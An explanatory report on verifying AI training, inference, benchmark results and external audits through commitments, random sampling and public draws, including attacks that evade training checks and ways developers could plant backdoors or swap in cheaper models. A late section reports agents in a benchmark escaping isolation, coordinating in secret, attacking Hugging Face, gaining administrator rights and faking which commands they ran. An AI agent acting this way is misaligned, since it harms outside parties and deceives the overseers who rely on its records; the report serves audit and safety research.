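In tests on three types of Nvidia GPU, the method kept the developer's and auditor's weights identical throughout the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor's rerun took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log for GPT-2 was about 18 to 20 megabytes per step, or at least 18 terabytes for a million steps. The auditor needed very little of the log, because it had to correct its rounding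 only about 20 times per step, but the developer could not tell in advance which roundings would need correcting.

This is an optimistic system, in which the client accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it. The auditor then reruns the whole training process and builds a Merkle tree from its own checkpoints. If its root differs from the developer's, the two compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first checkpoint at which they disagree. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to rerun only one segment to decide who is right, which also protects an honest developer from a false accusation.

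The log gives the developer a little freedom to cheat. If the developer knows which GPU the auditor will use and finds 20 values close enough to a midpoint, it can choose among 2²⁰ (about a million) versions of the model that would all pass. Srivastava and colleagues argue that these versions differ less than models trained on the same data in a different order, and that the developer therefore could not use them to plant a chosen backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). They leave a full analysis to future work.

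ZkAudit avoids the disagreement by using whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers, which lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets. Liu and Sharma avoid it mainly by rerunning steps on the same machine with the same compiled program.

#### Setting a tolerance

*OVIG* accepts small differences but measures them in a way that leaves little room for deception. A committee member reruns a selected segment, then calculates the gradient at both their own final weights and those the provider claimed. The gradient shows how the next step would change each weight. The differences between the two gradients must stay below limits set from honest runs on ten types of GPU.

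Each of many percentiles, such as the median and the 90th, has a separate limit, because an overall average could hide a large deviation in a few weights. To save time, members can compare a random sample of the gradient entries. Sampling 200,000 of the 24.9 million entries cut this part of the check from 7.3 seconds to 0.04 seconds and hardly changed the limits.

The researchers tested the check against an attacker that knew its limits. At each step it attacked, the attacker nudged the model towards a wrong answer as strongly as the check allowed. For each of three models, the researchers chose the 100 answers that the model had got right by the narrowest margins. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, the attacker changed 86 of the answers without the check and none when it had to stay within the limits.

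A proof-of-learning check, which measures the overall distance between two sets of weights, became weaker as segments grew longer. On the same model, it stopped every attack with one-step segments and none with 2,000-step segments.

Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal these attacks. In a separate test on ResNet-152, another image classifier, the attacker changed all ten answers it targeted, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

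The limits can also reject honest work. In the worst case, when the researchers set the limits using one dataset and applied them to training on another, the check rejected 1.1% of honest segments. If errors in different segments are independent, an honest provider that must pass 25 such checks would fail about 24% of the time. In most other tests, the check rejected 0.1% of honest segments or less, which would make the provider's failure rate at most about 2.5%. An auditor therefore needs to set the limits using training that closely resembles the audited run.

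### What the sampling rates achieve

The attack results in *OVIG* apply only to segments that the committee opens. A run of a million steps, split into segments of 2,000, has 500 segments. *OVIG* presents opening 5% of them, or 25, as a practical choice. A committee of five then adds 14.3% to the run's computation. A single bad segment has a 5% chance of being opened, and with ten bad segments the chance of detection is about 40%.

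The system relies on a deposit to make such odds unattractive. Suppose that cheating saves the provider *C* in computing costs and brings it a private benefit *V* if it succeeds. Let *p* be the detection probability, *f* the chance that an honest provider fails by mistake and *R* the payment for the job. The forfeited deposit must then exceed

(*C* + (1 − *p*)*V*)/(*p* − *f*) − *R*

For the training job in the example, opening 1% of segments requires a deposit of about $2,436, opening 5% requires $493 and opening 15% requires $181. These amounts assume that the provider mainly wants to save on computing. If a hidden backdoor were worth $1 million to the provider, the deposit would have to be about $21 million with *p* = 5% and *f* = 0.5%.

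Liu and Sharma check individual training steps, so their chance of catching a developer depends on how many steps it corrupts. When they inserted undeclared text at random points and checked 1% of steps, they caught nearly every attack of a size that earlier research on poisoned training data had found large enough to matter. At that rate, a developer that put 250 undeclared documents into 250 different steps would escape detection about 8% of the time, but one that packed them into ten steps would escape about 90% of the time. The tests did not measure whether such a concentrated attack influences the model as strongly.

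The developer might also edit the weights directly. The system multiplies the weights by fixed matrices to get a much shorter list of numbers, called a sketch, and hashes the sketch so that it doesn't have to record every weight at every step. A random change to the weights almost always alters the sketch, but a carefully designed change may not, and the mathematical guarantee against such changes is weak.

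If the sketch reduces each row of 2,048 weights to 21 numbers, an edit that leaves the sketch unchanged must alter at least 22 weights in the same row. When the system reruns a step, it also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly. In a model with 2 billion weights, the chance that this weight is one of the 22 is about 1 in 90 million, so the case for the sketch depends on experiments. Liu and Sharma used optimisation to look for edits to a model with 100 million weights that would change its answers to certain inputs without showing up in the sketch. The sketch detected every edited model they report, but a better attack might evade it.

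Hidden data could also be built into the training program, so the system measures and limits the size of the compiled program. It offers no comparable guarantee about the starting weights and relies on the verifier being able to inspect them. An auditor of a fine-tuned model would therefore want a separate audit of its base model.

### From the audited model to the deployed one

A successful audit of a training run certifies one set of weights. The developer might then serve a different model to the public, such as a smaller one that is cheaper to run or a version with further, unaudited training. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can hash them and compare the result with the audited commitment. But customers of a commercial model usually see only its answers.

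#### Proofs of inference

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular answer came from the committed weights without revealing the weights. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use the same commitment in their proofs of training and of inference (running the trained model to get an answer), so the model that was audited has to be the one that produced the answer.

Sampling keeps the cost down. In one test of whether a film recommender was secretly ranking an item lower than its model implied, estimating the item's rank to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42. Estimating it to within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. The model was tiny compared with a modern language model. For the largest language models, such proofs still cost orders of magnitude more than producing the answers, according to *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable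 Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026).

A provider could commit to all of its answers and produce proofs only for those a later random draw selects. If it could not prove a selected answer, it would fail the check. This reduces the number of proofs, but each one still has to be feasible for the model.

#### Attested hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a report of what they loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The provider loads the audited model, and the customer checks that the hash in the report matches the audited commitment. The customer can also ask the chip to include a recent beacon value in the report, which shows that the provider has not reused an old report.

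This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but it requires trust in the manufacturer and in the chip's physical security. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. The attacker could then sign reports for a model that no protected chip had loaded. A report from one server also covers only that server, so an auditor would have to draw servers at random from a complete list or require a report with every answer.

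#### Random checks of served requests

An auditor can also rerun a sample of real requests on the audited model. The provider should record each request, its answer and any random seed it used, and commit to the day's records before a beacon value selects some of them. Otherwise the provider could use a cheaper model for the requests the auditor will not check. If 1% of answers came from the cheaper model, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

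The provider could give customers a signed receipt with each answer. Customers could then check that the day's commitment includes their requests, which would stop the provider from leaving any out. They would also have to agree to let an auditor read their requests, which is difficult when these contain medical or business secrets.

A wrong answer is harder to recognise than a wrong training step. Language models write one word or part of a word at a time, and a small numerical difference can change one word and then everything after it. The auditor can feed the recorded answer to the audited model and check at each point how likely the model was to choose the recorded word, instead of comparing complete texts. Answers from a similar but cheaper model might still pass this test most of the time.

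Shang and colleagues measured how strongly an audit signal responds to such substitution in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. On a scale up to 1, the signal's strength was about 0.45*x*⁰·⁴¹, where *x* is the cost of the promised model divided by that of the substitute. A substitute that costs half as much gives a signal of about 0.60, and one that costs about a seventh as much gives a signal of 1. The substitutions that save the most may therefore be the easiest to detect.

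Their main argument is about deterrence. Several networks, including EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn, pay independent providers to run language models. Each provider puts up a stake, and a verifier reruns randomly chosen requests. A provider caught cheating loses part of its stake. Let *S* be the stake, *c* the probability of a check, *α* the share of the stake that a caught provider loses and *Δ* the amount that it saves by cheating once. The networks' security rests on the condition

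*cαS* ≥ *Δ*

This is the threshold from the inspection game in another form. With *c* = 1%, *α* = 20% and *Δ* = $1, a stake of $500 is just enough.

The condition holds for one decision but not for a provider that cheats in every round. Each detected violation shrinks the stake, so later penalties are smaller, while the saving remains $1. After *t* rounds the expected stake is $500 × 0.998ᵗ. It falls to half after about 346 rounds, when the expected penalty for cheating is only 50 cents. Shang and colleagues show that deterring this behaviour requires at least

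*cαS* ≥ *Δ*(1 + *δcα*/(1 − *δ*))

Here *δ* is the weight that the provider gives to the next round relative to the present one. It depends mostly on the chance that the provider will still be in the network. The stake has to be about 4% larger than under the simple condition at *δ* = 0.95, and three times as large at *δ* = 0.999.

Shang and colleagues calculate that, for values of *δ* between 0.92 and 0.98, all three networks meet the simple condition but fail the stricter one. At 0.95, a provider that always cheated would earn 5.4 to 8.2% more than an honest one on EigenAI, 2.6 to 3.9% more on VeriLLM and 1.5 to 2.5% more on Sertn. They estimated these gains from prices and published rules and did not observe cheating. The values of *δ* they chose look too low, because their own estimates of how often providers leave and what their locked capital costs imply about 0.985 to 0.995. Using that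 range would raise the required stake in the example by roughly 13 to 40%.

One proposal is to check providers with worse records more often and punish them more severely, and to release stakes only gradually. In simulations, this reduced the profit from cheating by 31 to 54%. Taking the whole stake after the first detected violation would eliminate that profit. For a large AI developer, a regulator could achieve much the same with a fine that does not shrink after each offence, or by cancelling a licence. The analysis assumes an honest verifier that never makes mistakes. Confiscating the whole stake would be harsh if a rounding difference could trigger it.

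Even if the weights match, the public may be using a different system from the one the auditor examined. The developer may have changed the model's hidden instructions, removed a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or connected the model to new tools. The commitment and the check of served requests therefore have to cover the instructions, filters and tools as well as the weights.

### The distance to frontier training runs

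The published tests of training audits used models far smaller than those that frontier developers build.

| System | Largest test with reported costs | What it checks | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Small image classifiers and a film recommender | Every step, by proof | 48 to 328 seconds to prove one step on one image |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million weights | The whole run, if an auditor challenges it | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, plus the auditor's rerun |
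| *OVIG* | 24.9 million trained weights in a model of about 4 billion | 5% of segments | 1.14 times the computing cost |
| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion weights | 1% of steps | At most 1.19 times the run time and 1.11 times the memory |

Liu and Sharma measured their overhead on two GPUs over 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-weight model released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens with over 16,000 GPUs. By the usual rule of thumb of about six operations per weight per token, training Llama took some 30 million times as much computing.

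The percentages may stay similar at larger scales, and the overhead in Liu and Sharma's tests was lowest when the GPUs spent much of their time exchanging data, as they do in large clusters. But an auditor who reruns segments independently needs enough hardware. Rerunning 1% of a 100-day training run takes a day on a cluster of the same size, or 100 days on one a hundredth as large, if the model fits on it. Few organisations apart from the developer's competitors own such clusters. Renting the developer's machines would be cheaper and keep its secrets on site, but the auditor would have to trust hardware that the developer controls.

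Large clusters also make exact reruns harder. They split each calculation across thousands of chips, and a failed chip can force the developer to restart from a checkpoint with a different arrangement of chips. Srivastava and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work.

Much of the later training of language models uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts at a task and learns from their scores. The systems in the table take the training data as given and check how the developer used it to update the weights, so an auditor would also have to check where the attempts and scores came from. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of training data, proof-of-learning and verifiable audits among the unsolved problems. Newer systems have greatly reduced the resources needed for spot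 checks, but nobody has yet published a test on a frontier training run.

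## How can a claim about a model's behaviour be checked on a publicly drawn test set?

A matching hash can show that a developer is serving the audited model, but not how that model behaves. Suppose the developer claims that its model gives a harmful answer to at most 2% of questions about medicines. To check this, someone has to ask the model many such questions and judge each answer, which is expensive if the judge has to be a pharmacist.

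Under commit-sample-prove, the developer would prove its result on every test question, which still takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies a method that needs less computation, in which the developer judges a large sample of answers and the auditor repeats a few of those judgements.

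In an interactive proof, a powerful party that may be lying answers a weaker party's challenges until the weaker party is convinced. A proof of proximity only has to show that a claim is close to the truth, so the auditor doesn't need to read most of the answers. The tolerance gap *g* is the distance between a result that should pass and one that should fail. If a model with a harmful rate of 2% should pass and one with a rate above 4% should fail, *g* is 0.02. A model with a rate in between may pass or fail.

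The developer then has to judge on the order of 1/*g*² answers, or 2,500, and the auditor on the order of 1/*g*, or 50. Both figures leave out constant factors that turn out to matter.

### Spot-checking the developer's marks

The simplest version has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses 2,500 questions at random and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer puts them to the model, marks each answer as harmful or harmless, and returns all 2,500 marks.
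3. The auditor counts the harmful marks and rejects the claim if there are more than 75, which is 3%.
4. The auditor picks some of the questions at random, puts them to the model and judges the answers itself. If it finds a single false mark, it rejects the claim.

If a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, an honest developer will report about 50 among 2,500 answers, and more than 75 in fewer than one sample in 1,000. A model with a rate of 4% gives about 100 harmful answers, so a dishonest developer has to mark 25 of them as harmless to bring the count down to 75. The auditor then has to find at least one of 25 false marks among 2,500, the same proportion as the ten bad records among 1,000 in the earlier example. It has about a 40% chance of doing so with 50 checks, and needs about 280 checks to reach 95%.

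Couteau and colleagues give a sample size for the developer that works for any rate:

*m* = 8 ln(2/*δ*)/*g*²

Here the total chance of a wrong verdict is at most 2*δ*. With *δ* = 0.05, *m* is about 74,000. The formula has to cover rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Variation is much smaller near 2%, so 2,500 answers are enough in the example.

Low variation also makes the developer's help less valuable. An auditor working alone could tell a rate of 2% from one of 4% by judging about 800 answers, with a 5% chance of error either way, and the spot check saves about two-thirds of that work. Telling 50% from 52% would take about 6,800 answers alone and about 300 with the developer's help. The saving also grows as the gap between the rates narrows. Telling 2% from 2.5% takes about 9,500 answers alone and 1,200 with help. If the claim is that the model never gives a harmful answer,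 the auditor hardly needs the developer, because 150 harmless answers in a row rule out a rate of 2% with 95% confidence.

Couteau and colleagues prove that, for rates well away from 0 and 100%, no other protocol can do much better than 1/*g* for the auditor and 1/*g*² for the two sides together. They also prove that an honest developer must accept some risk of failing unless the two sides examine a fixed share of all possible questions.

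Most of their mathematics is for reducing the amount of data sent. The developer first states only the total number of harmful answers, rather than returning every mark. It then splits the list in half and states a total for each half, and the auditor picks one half at random. They repeat this until one answer is left, which the auditor judges. If the first total is false, at least one half must also have a false total, so some sequences of picks end at a false mark. The saving is trivial in this example, because 2,500 yes-or-no marks fit into about 300 bytes.

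The same method can verify any claim that can be stated as a rate or a comparison of rates. An accuracy claim needs one rate. A claim that a model approves men and women equally often needs four: for each group, the share of all cases that are from that group, and the share that are from that group and approved.

### One test set for many auditors

If ten auditors each chose their own 2,500 questions, the developer would have to judge 25,000 answers. Couteau and colleagues avoid this with a reusable public audit set. The set requires a generator, a program that turns a string of random bits into a test question and always produces the same question from the same bits. A simple generator might use the bits to pick a medicine, a type of patient and a question from fixed lists.

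The parties first fix the model, the question generator, the scoring rules, the sample size and the rule for deriving the random bits. They also name a future public value, such as the result of a particular lottery draw or a value from a randomness beacon. Once that value appears, anyone can use it with the rule and the generator to produce the same 2,500 questions. The developer runs the model on them and marks its answers once, and each auditor can check as many of the marks as it likes.

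The proof assumes that the developer cannot change the model after the draw. The developer should therefore commit to the weights before the draw, and the auditor has to confirm that its questions go to the committed model.

One test set can also be used to check several claims. With *k* scoring rules, the formula for the sample size becomes 8 ln(2*k*/*δ*)/*g*², so ten rules need only about 60% more questions than one. The developer has to mark each answer under each rule, but it runs the model only once. The rules must be fixed before the draw, because a developer that had already seen the answers could propose a rule that happened to make them look good.

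#### Why the auditor still needs its own randomness

If the same lottery result chose both the 2,500 questions and the 280 marks for the auditor to check, the developer could put its 25 false marks among the other 2,220.

The auditor must therefore choose its checks at random after the developer hands over its marks. It can choose privately, as Couteau and colleagues assume, or use a second beacon value published after the developer commits to its marks, so that a relying party can check the selection too. In the version with repeated halving, the auditor needs a new random choice at every split, made after the developer states both totals.

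#### Why the set expires

After the lottery draw, the 2,500 questions are public, and a developer can train its next model on them. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 filled in hidden answers from MMLU, a widely used public benchmark, 57% of the time, far more often than it would by chance.

The test set remains a fair test of the model that the developer committed to before the draw, however many auditors use it. Any later version, even a slightly changed one, needs a new public value and a new set of questions. The generator can stay the same as long as it can produce far more questions than a model could memorise, but the developer has to pay for another round of judging. For a company that updates its model every few weeks, repeated judging could become the main cost.

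### Generated questions and real ones

A certificate based on generated questions covers only questions from that generator. Real patients may write less clearly, leave out important details or ask about combinations of medicines that the generator never produces.

Couteau and colleagues show how a known limit on this difference would carry over to the audit's result. If no class of questions, however defined, differs in frequency by more than 3 percentage points between the generated questions and the real ones, the harmful rate can also differ by at most 3 points. An audit that rules out a rate above 4% on generated questions then also rules out a rate above 7% on real questions. Their protocol does not establish such a limit, and doing so may take a large sample of real questions.

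Small groups need a much closer match. If questions about children make up 5% of the generated set and frequencies can differ by 1 percentage point, the formula allows the harmful rate on those questions to differ by up to 50 points, which would make the result for that group almost useless.

The auditor can use real questions instead, but it must collect the full sample of order 1/*g*² itself. For rates well away from 0 and 100%, Couteau and colleagues prove that no exchange with the developer can reduce this number. A dishonest developer can behave exactly as an honest one would if real users asked easier questions, and the auditor can detect this only from its own sample. The auditor still has to judge only a few of the answers, so real questions are practical when they are easy to collect and the answers take a lot of work to judge. Other auditors could reuse the set, but they would have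 to trust whoever collected it.

Even a perfect sample of ordinary questions measures only how often the model gives harmful answers in ordinary use. Someone who wants a dangerous answer will keep rewording the question until the model gives one, and a 2% rate on the sample does not show how long that would take.

### When the two sides score differently

In the spot check, one false mark is enough to reject the claim. This is reasonable if a computer can score the answers, but two pharmacists may disagree about whether a vague warning makes an answer harmful. An honest developer would then fail because of a borderline case.

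Couteau and colleagues allow for this by counting mismatches. Let *κ* be the mean disagreement between the two scorers, which for yes-or-no marks is the share of answers that they mark differently. The audit can work only if

*g* > 2*κ*

The factor of 2 arises because disagreement can move the two rates being compared towards each other. A model with a rate of 2% by the developer's marks may have a rate as high as 2% + *κ* by the auditor's, and one with a rate of 4% may have a rate as low as 4% − *κ*. The auditor can tell them apart only if 2% + *κ* is less than 4% − *κ*. With *g* = 0.02, the scorers must therefore disagree on fewer than 1% of answers. They will easily agree on most answers, because most are plainly harmless. But only about 2% are harmful, so the limit can be hard to meet if many of those are borderline.

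The auditor accepts the claim if mismatches make up no more than *g*/2 of its checks, or 1% here. An honest developer produces mismatches at a rate of about *κ*, while a false claim produces them at a rate of at least about *g* − *κ*. The closer these two rates are, the more checks it takes to tell them apart. The auditor needs on the order of *g*/(*g* − 2*κ*)² checks, and the developer has to judge on the order of 1/(*g* − 2*κ*)² answers.

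| Share of answers scored differently | Developer judges (before constants) | Auditor judges (before constants) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 200 |
| 0.9% | 250,000 | 5,000 |

In the last row, the auditor judges more answers than it would need to measure the rate by its own standard without any help.

The auditor can make fewer checks when scores are on a scale, such as a harm rating from 0 to 1, and the scorers usually give close but rarely identical scores. The auditor then counts only differences larger than an agreed size. In one example, where the scores always lie within 0.1 of each other, this reduces the number of checks from about 2,100 to 100, again ignoring constant factors.

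The protocol assumes a known limit on disagreement between the developer's scorer and the auditor's, so the two sides would have to measure it beforehand, for instance by both scoring a set of practice answers. The protocol also certifies the rate according to the developer's scorer, which gives the developer a reason to choose a lenient one. The auditor is protected because a scorer much more lenient than the auditor's own would exceed the limit.

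Mismatches can also arise because a language model's output is usually partly random. The auditor may get a harmless answer to a question that produced a harmful one for the developer. In *InfiCoEvalChain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran models ten times each on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, with slightly different settings. The scores had an average standard deviation of 1.67 points, more than the 0.91 points that separated the top ten models on the leaderboard. The audit rule can reduce this variation by fixing the model's settings and random seed along with the questions, although different hardware may still produce different answers.

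### Private test sets

A private benchmark can stay in use longer than a public audit set, but someone has to check its quality, because badly worded questions or wrong reference answers could make a dangerous model look safe.

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) proposes a spot check of the questions. The owner commits to every item, the auditor picks 100 at random, and the owner opens them. If fewer than 95% of the benchmark's items are good, the chance that all 100 pass is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Requiring all 100 to pass is strict on honest owners, since a benchmark with 1% flawed items would fail about 63% of the time. An auditor could instead draw a larger sample and allow a few flawed items.

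The owner could still show the auditor good questions and use different ones to test models. Rajore and colleagues therefore want the owner to give the same commitment to auditors and model developers, and to prove that each test used the committed questions. The owner can use a zero-knowledge proof, or the test can run on protected hardware that checks the questions against the commitment.

The auditor draws the sample in *TRUCE*, so, as Karamuk and colleagues point out, third parties cannot check the selection.

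PeerBench, the platform that Wohnig and colleagues propose, would use a public source of randomness to decide which items to reveal. Contributors write tests and commit to them before the platform runs them on any model. Reviewers rate the tests' quality from small random portions, shown in a form that is hard to copy. When the platform retires a test, it publishes the whole test with the models' answers and never uses it to score another model. Wohnig and colleagues do not specify the random source or the timing of the draw, but NoCherry specifies both.

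A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every test question, so the questions often stop being secret after the first test. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey of published research which estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks to closed models in this way. Wohnig and colleagues think it is fairest to use questions written before the models came out, put them to all models at the same time and then discard them. But developers would have to wait for the next test date, and somebody would have to keep writing good questions. PeerBench's prototype instead scores models on request, and its designers acknowledge that a new model's first score may be inflated if its developer saw the questions when an earlier model was tested.

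### Spreading the scoring among many parties

Several projects from 2026 try to make benchmark results trustworthy by dividing the work of evaluation. They mostly protect the scores and do not replace a public draw of the questions.

Yang and colleagues have many independent evaluators test the same model on different hardware and with different settings. Each evaluator pays a deposit, commits to its score and reveals it after the deadline, so nobody can copy another's score. The evaluators then share a fixed reward based on how close their scores are to the median. The spread between repeated evaluations fell from 1.67 points to 0.28. Averaging ten independent runs would by itself reduce it to about 0.53, so much of the improvement may come from averaging.

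Rewarding evaluators for reporting scores close to the median encourages them to agree, even if their scores are inaccurate. If the developer has already published a score, an evaluator can report that number without running the model and earn the full reward if enough others do the same. Having evaluators commit to their scores does not prevent this. Drawing the test set after they sign up would make it harder, because there would be no published score for that set.

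*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) addresses bias in language models that act as judges by requiring each judge to commit to its score for an answer before it learns which model wrote it. In a pilot with 58 questions, seven judges scored answers from three models with and without the name of the model that wrote them. On subjective questions, the name made a statistically significant difference, at the 5% level, for 2 of 18 pairs of judge and answering model. On factual questions it did so for 1 of 18, about what chance would produce. The evidence of bias is therefore weak, and the commitment cannot stop a judge from recognising a model by its style. But the same rule would be useful when a developer and an auditor score answers separately, because neither could adjust its scores after seeing the other's.

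*DEP* (2026) keeps a benchmark's correct answers and scoring program on the benchmark's own server, so whoever runs the test never receives them. This makes it harder for the answers to leak into training data, but users have to trust the server to score correctly.

These projects have reached different stages, and the designs that include a public draw are the furthest from regular use:

| Work | What has been built |
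|---|---|
| Couteau and colleagues | No implementation reported |
| Wohnig and colleagues | A public prototype of PeerBench; the publicly drawn audit is only a sketch |
| Karamuk and colleagues | Working software for NoCherry, tested on local servers but not yet in production |
| Rajore and colleagues | A platform for testing models on private benchmarks; the audit of the questions is only described |
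| Yang and colleagues | A working platform, with a public release promised |
| Pardasani and Singh | A demonstration on a test blockchain |
| *DEP* | A toolkit, run on 10 benchmarks with 12 models in January 2026 |

The *TRUCE* platform gives an idea of how much extra time and data transfer it takes to keep both the questions and the model secret. On protected hardware, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights took about 1% longer per question than on an ordinary machine. With a purely cryptographic method, which doesn't require trusting the hardware, each question took about 12 seconds instead of 0.05, and the two sides had to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data for a test of 5,153 questions.

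## Do audits of AI developers use public draws today, and how could they?

Outside assessors of frontier AI developers examine what they and the developer have agreed on. As of late 2026, no announced arrangement between them includes a public draw.

For a long time, outsiders had little to choose from when deciding what to test. They often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Access widened during 2026. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed one section of a risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had written about its own systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

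In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team began receiving such access in October. OpenAI began its programme in November with four assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Who chooses the material |
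|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's controls | The two sides agree on claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The agreement fixes the run; METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests of alignment | The agreement covers selected tests and a handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
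| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The announcements do not make this clear |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length, welcomes the choice of assessors and concludes that the terms fall short of the September promise. Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

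The terms do provide some protection against OpenAI selecting evidence that flatters it. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can also explain publicly how these limits affected its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential. METR's run is the largest one, so OpenAI has less freedom than if it picked a run by hand.

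A relying party still cannot tell whether the tests Transluce sees resemble the ones it doesn't. OpenAI could settle this by committing to a list of all its alignment tests and using a beacon value to pick some of them. The same method would work for interviews. If 5 of 200 employees know about a concealed problem, a company that picks 20 people to be interviewed could leave out all five, while a random 20 would include at least one of them about 41% of the time.

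Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes another way to decide what to examine, in which the developer states its safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. One claim that Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use. A single counterexample refutes this claim, however the evaluators find it. Supporting the claim is harder, because sessions without such attempts are evidence about the rest only if they were selected at random.

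### How METR got its transcripts

METR's investigation of a security incident in July 2026 gives the most detailed public record of how such evidence reaches an outsider. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on a board they improvised, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

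METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and that METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for data. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. For the third, it supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board.

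The later visits led METR to expand and revise its report significantly. Someone who searches for known signs of an intrusion finds agents that behaved as they expected, so a first selection made this way can be misleading even if everyone is honest.

METR used random sampling to check whether the larger set was complete. It drew 100 of roughly 63,000 messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The reasoning is sound because if 5% of messages had come from agents outside the dataset, METR would have found transcripts for all 100 less than 1% of the time.

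Such a test can easily miss agents that sent few messages. If 50 agents had sent two messages each and OpenAI's search had missed all of them, a sample of 100 messages would have had only about a 15% chance of including any of their messages. METR also drew the sample privately, from a copy of the board that OpenAI supplied. There is no sign that either organization interfered with the sample, but outsiders have to trust that neither did.

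The agents could also make the records unreliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent ran one command but made it look as if it had run another. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over a system that ran it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but cannot rule it out.

If a separate logging system had published a hash of the board every hour, investigators could have detected any later change to the hashed messages. Hashes would not have exposed the faked commands, because those entries were false when the system recorded them. The software that makes an AI developer's commitments therefore has to be out of reach of the developer's models as well as its staff.

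### What laws and proposed standards add

The new assessments are voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November programme as support for that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

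Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require providers of general-purpose AI models to hand over documents. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission uses these powers in response to a concern about a particular provider or model, and the Act does not require it to select providers or models by lot.

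In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits starting in 2028. Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with who may verify or audit AI systems. A public draw would suit a yearly audit because the date need not be secret.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), is the most developed proposal for a standard. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. A public draw would be most useful towards the top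 of this scale, where the auditor can no longer assume good faith and let the developer suggest what to read.

### A design for a yearly audit

No frontier developer has announced an audit with a public draw, but the components needed for one exist. Suppose the 1,000 records in the running example are a year's internal safety records, and the auditor again has time to read 100.

Before the year begins, the developer and the auditor publish a rule that sorts records into three classes and sets a sampling rate for each:

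| Class | Examples | Records | Rate | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Tests for dangerous capabilities, serious incidents, decisions to override a safeguard | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Medium | Other safety tests, alerts from monitoring systems | 360 | 10% | 36 |
| Low | Routine checks and approvals | 600 | 4% | 24 |

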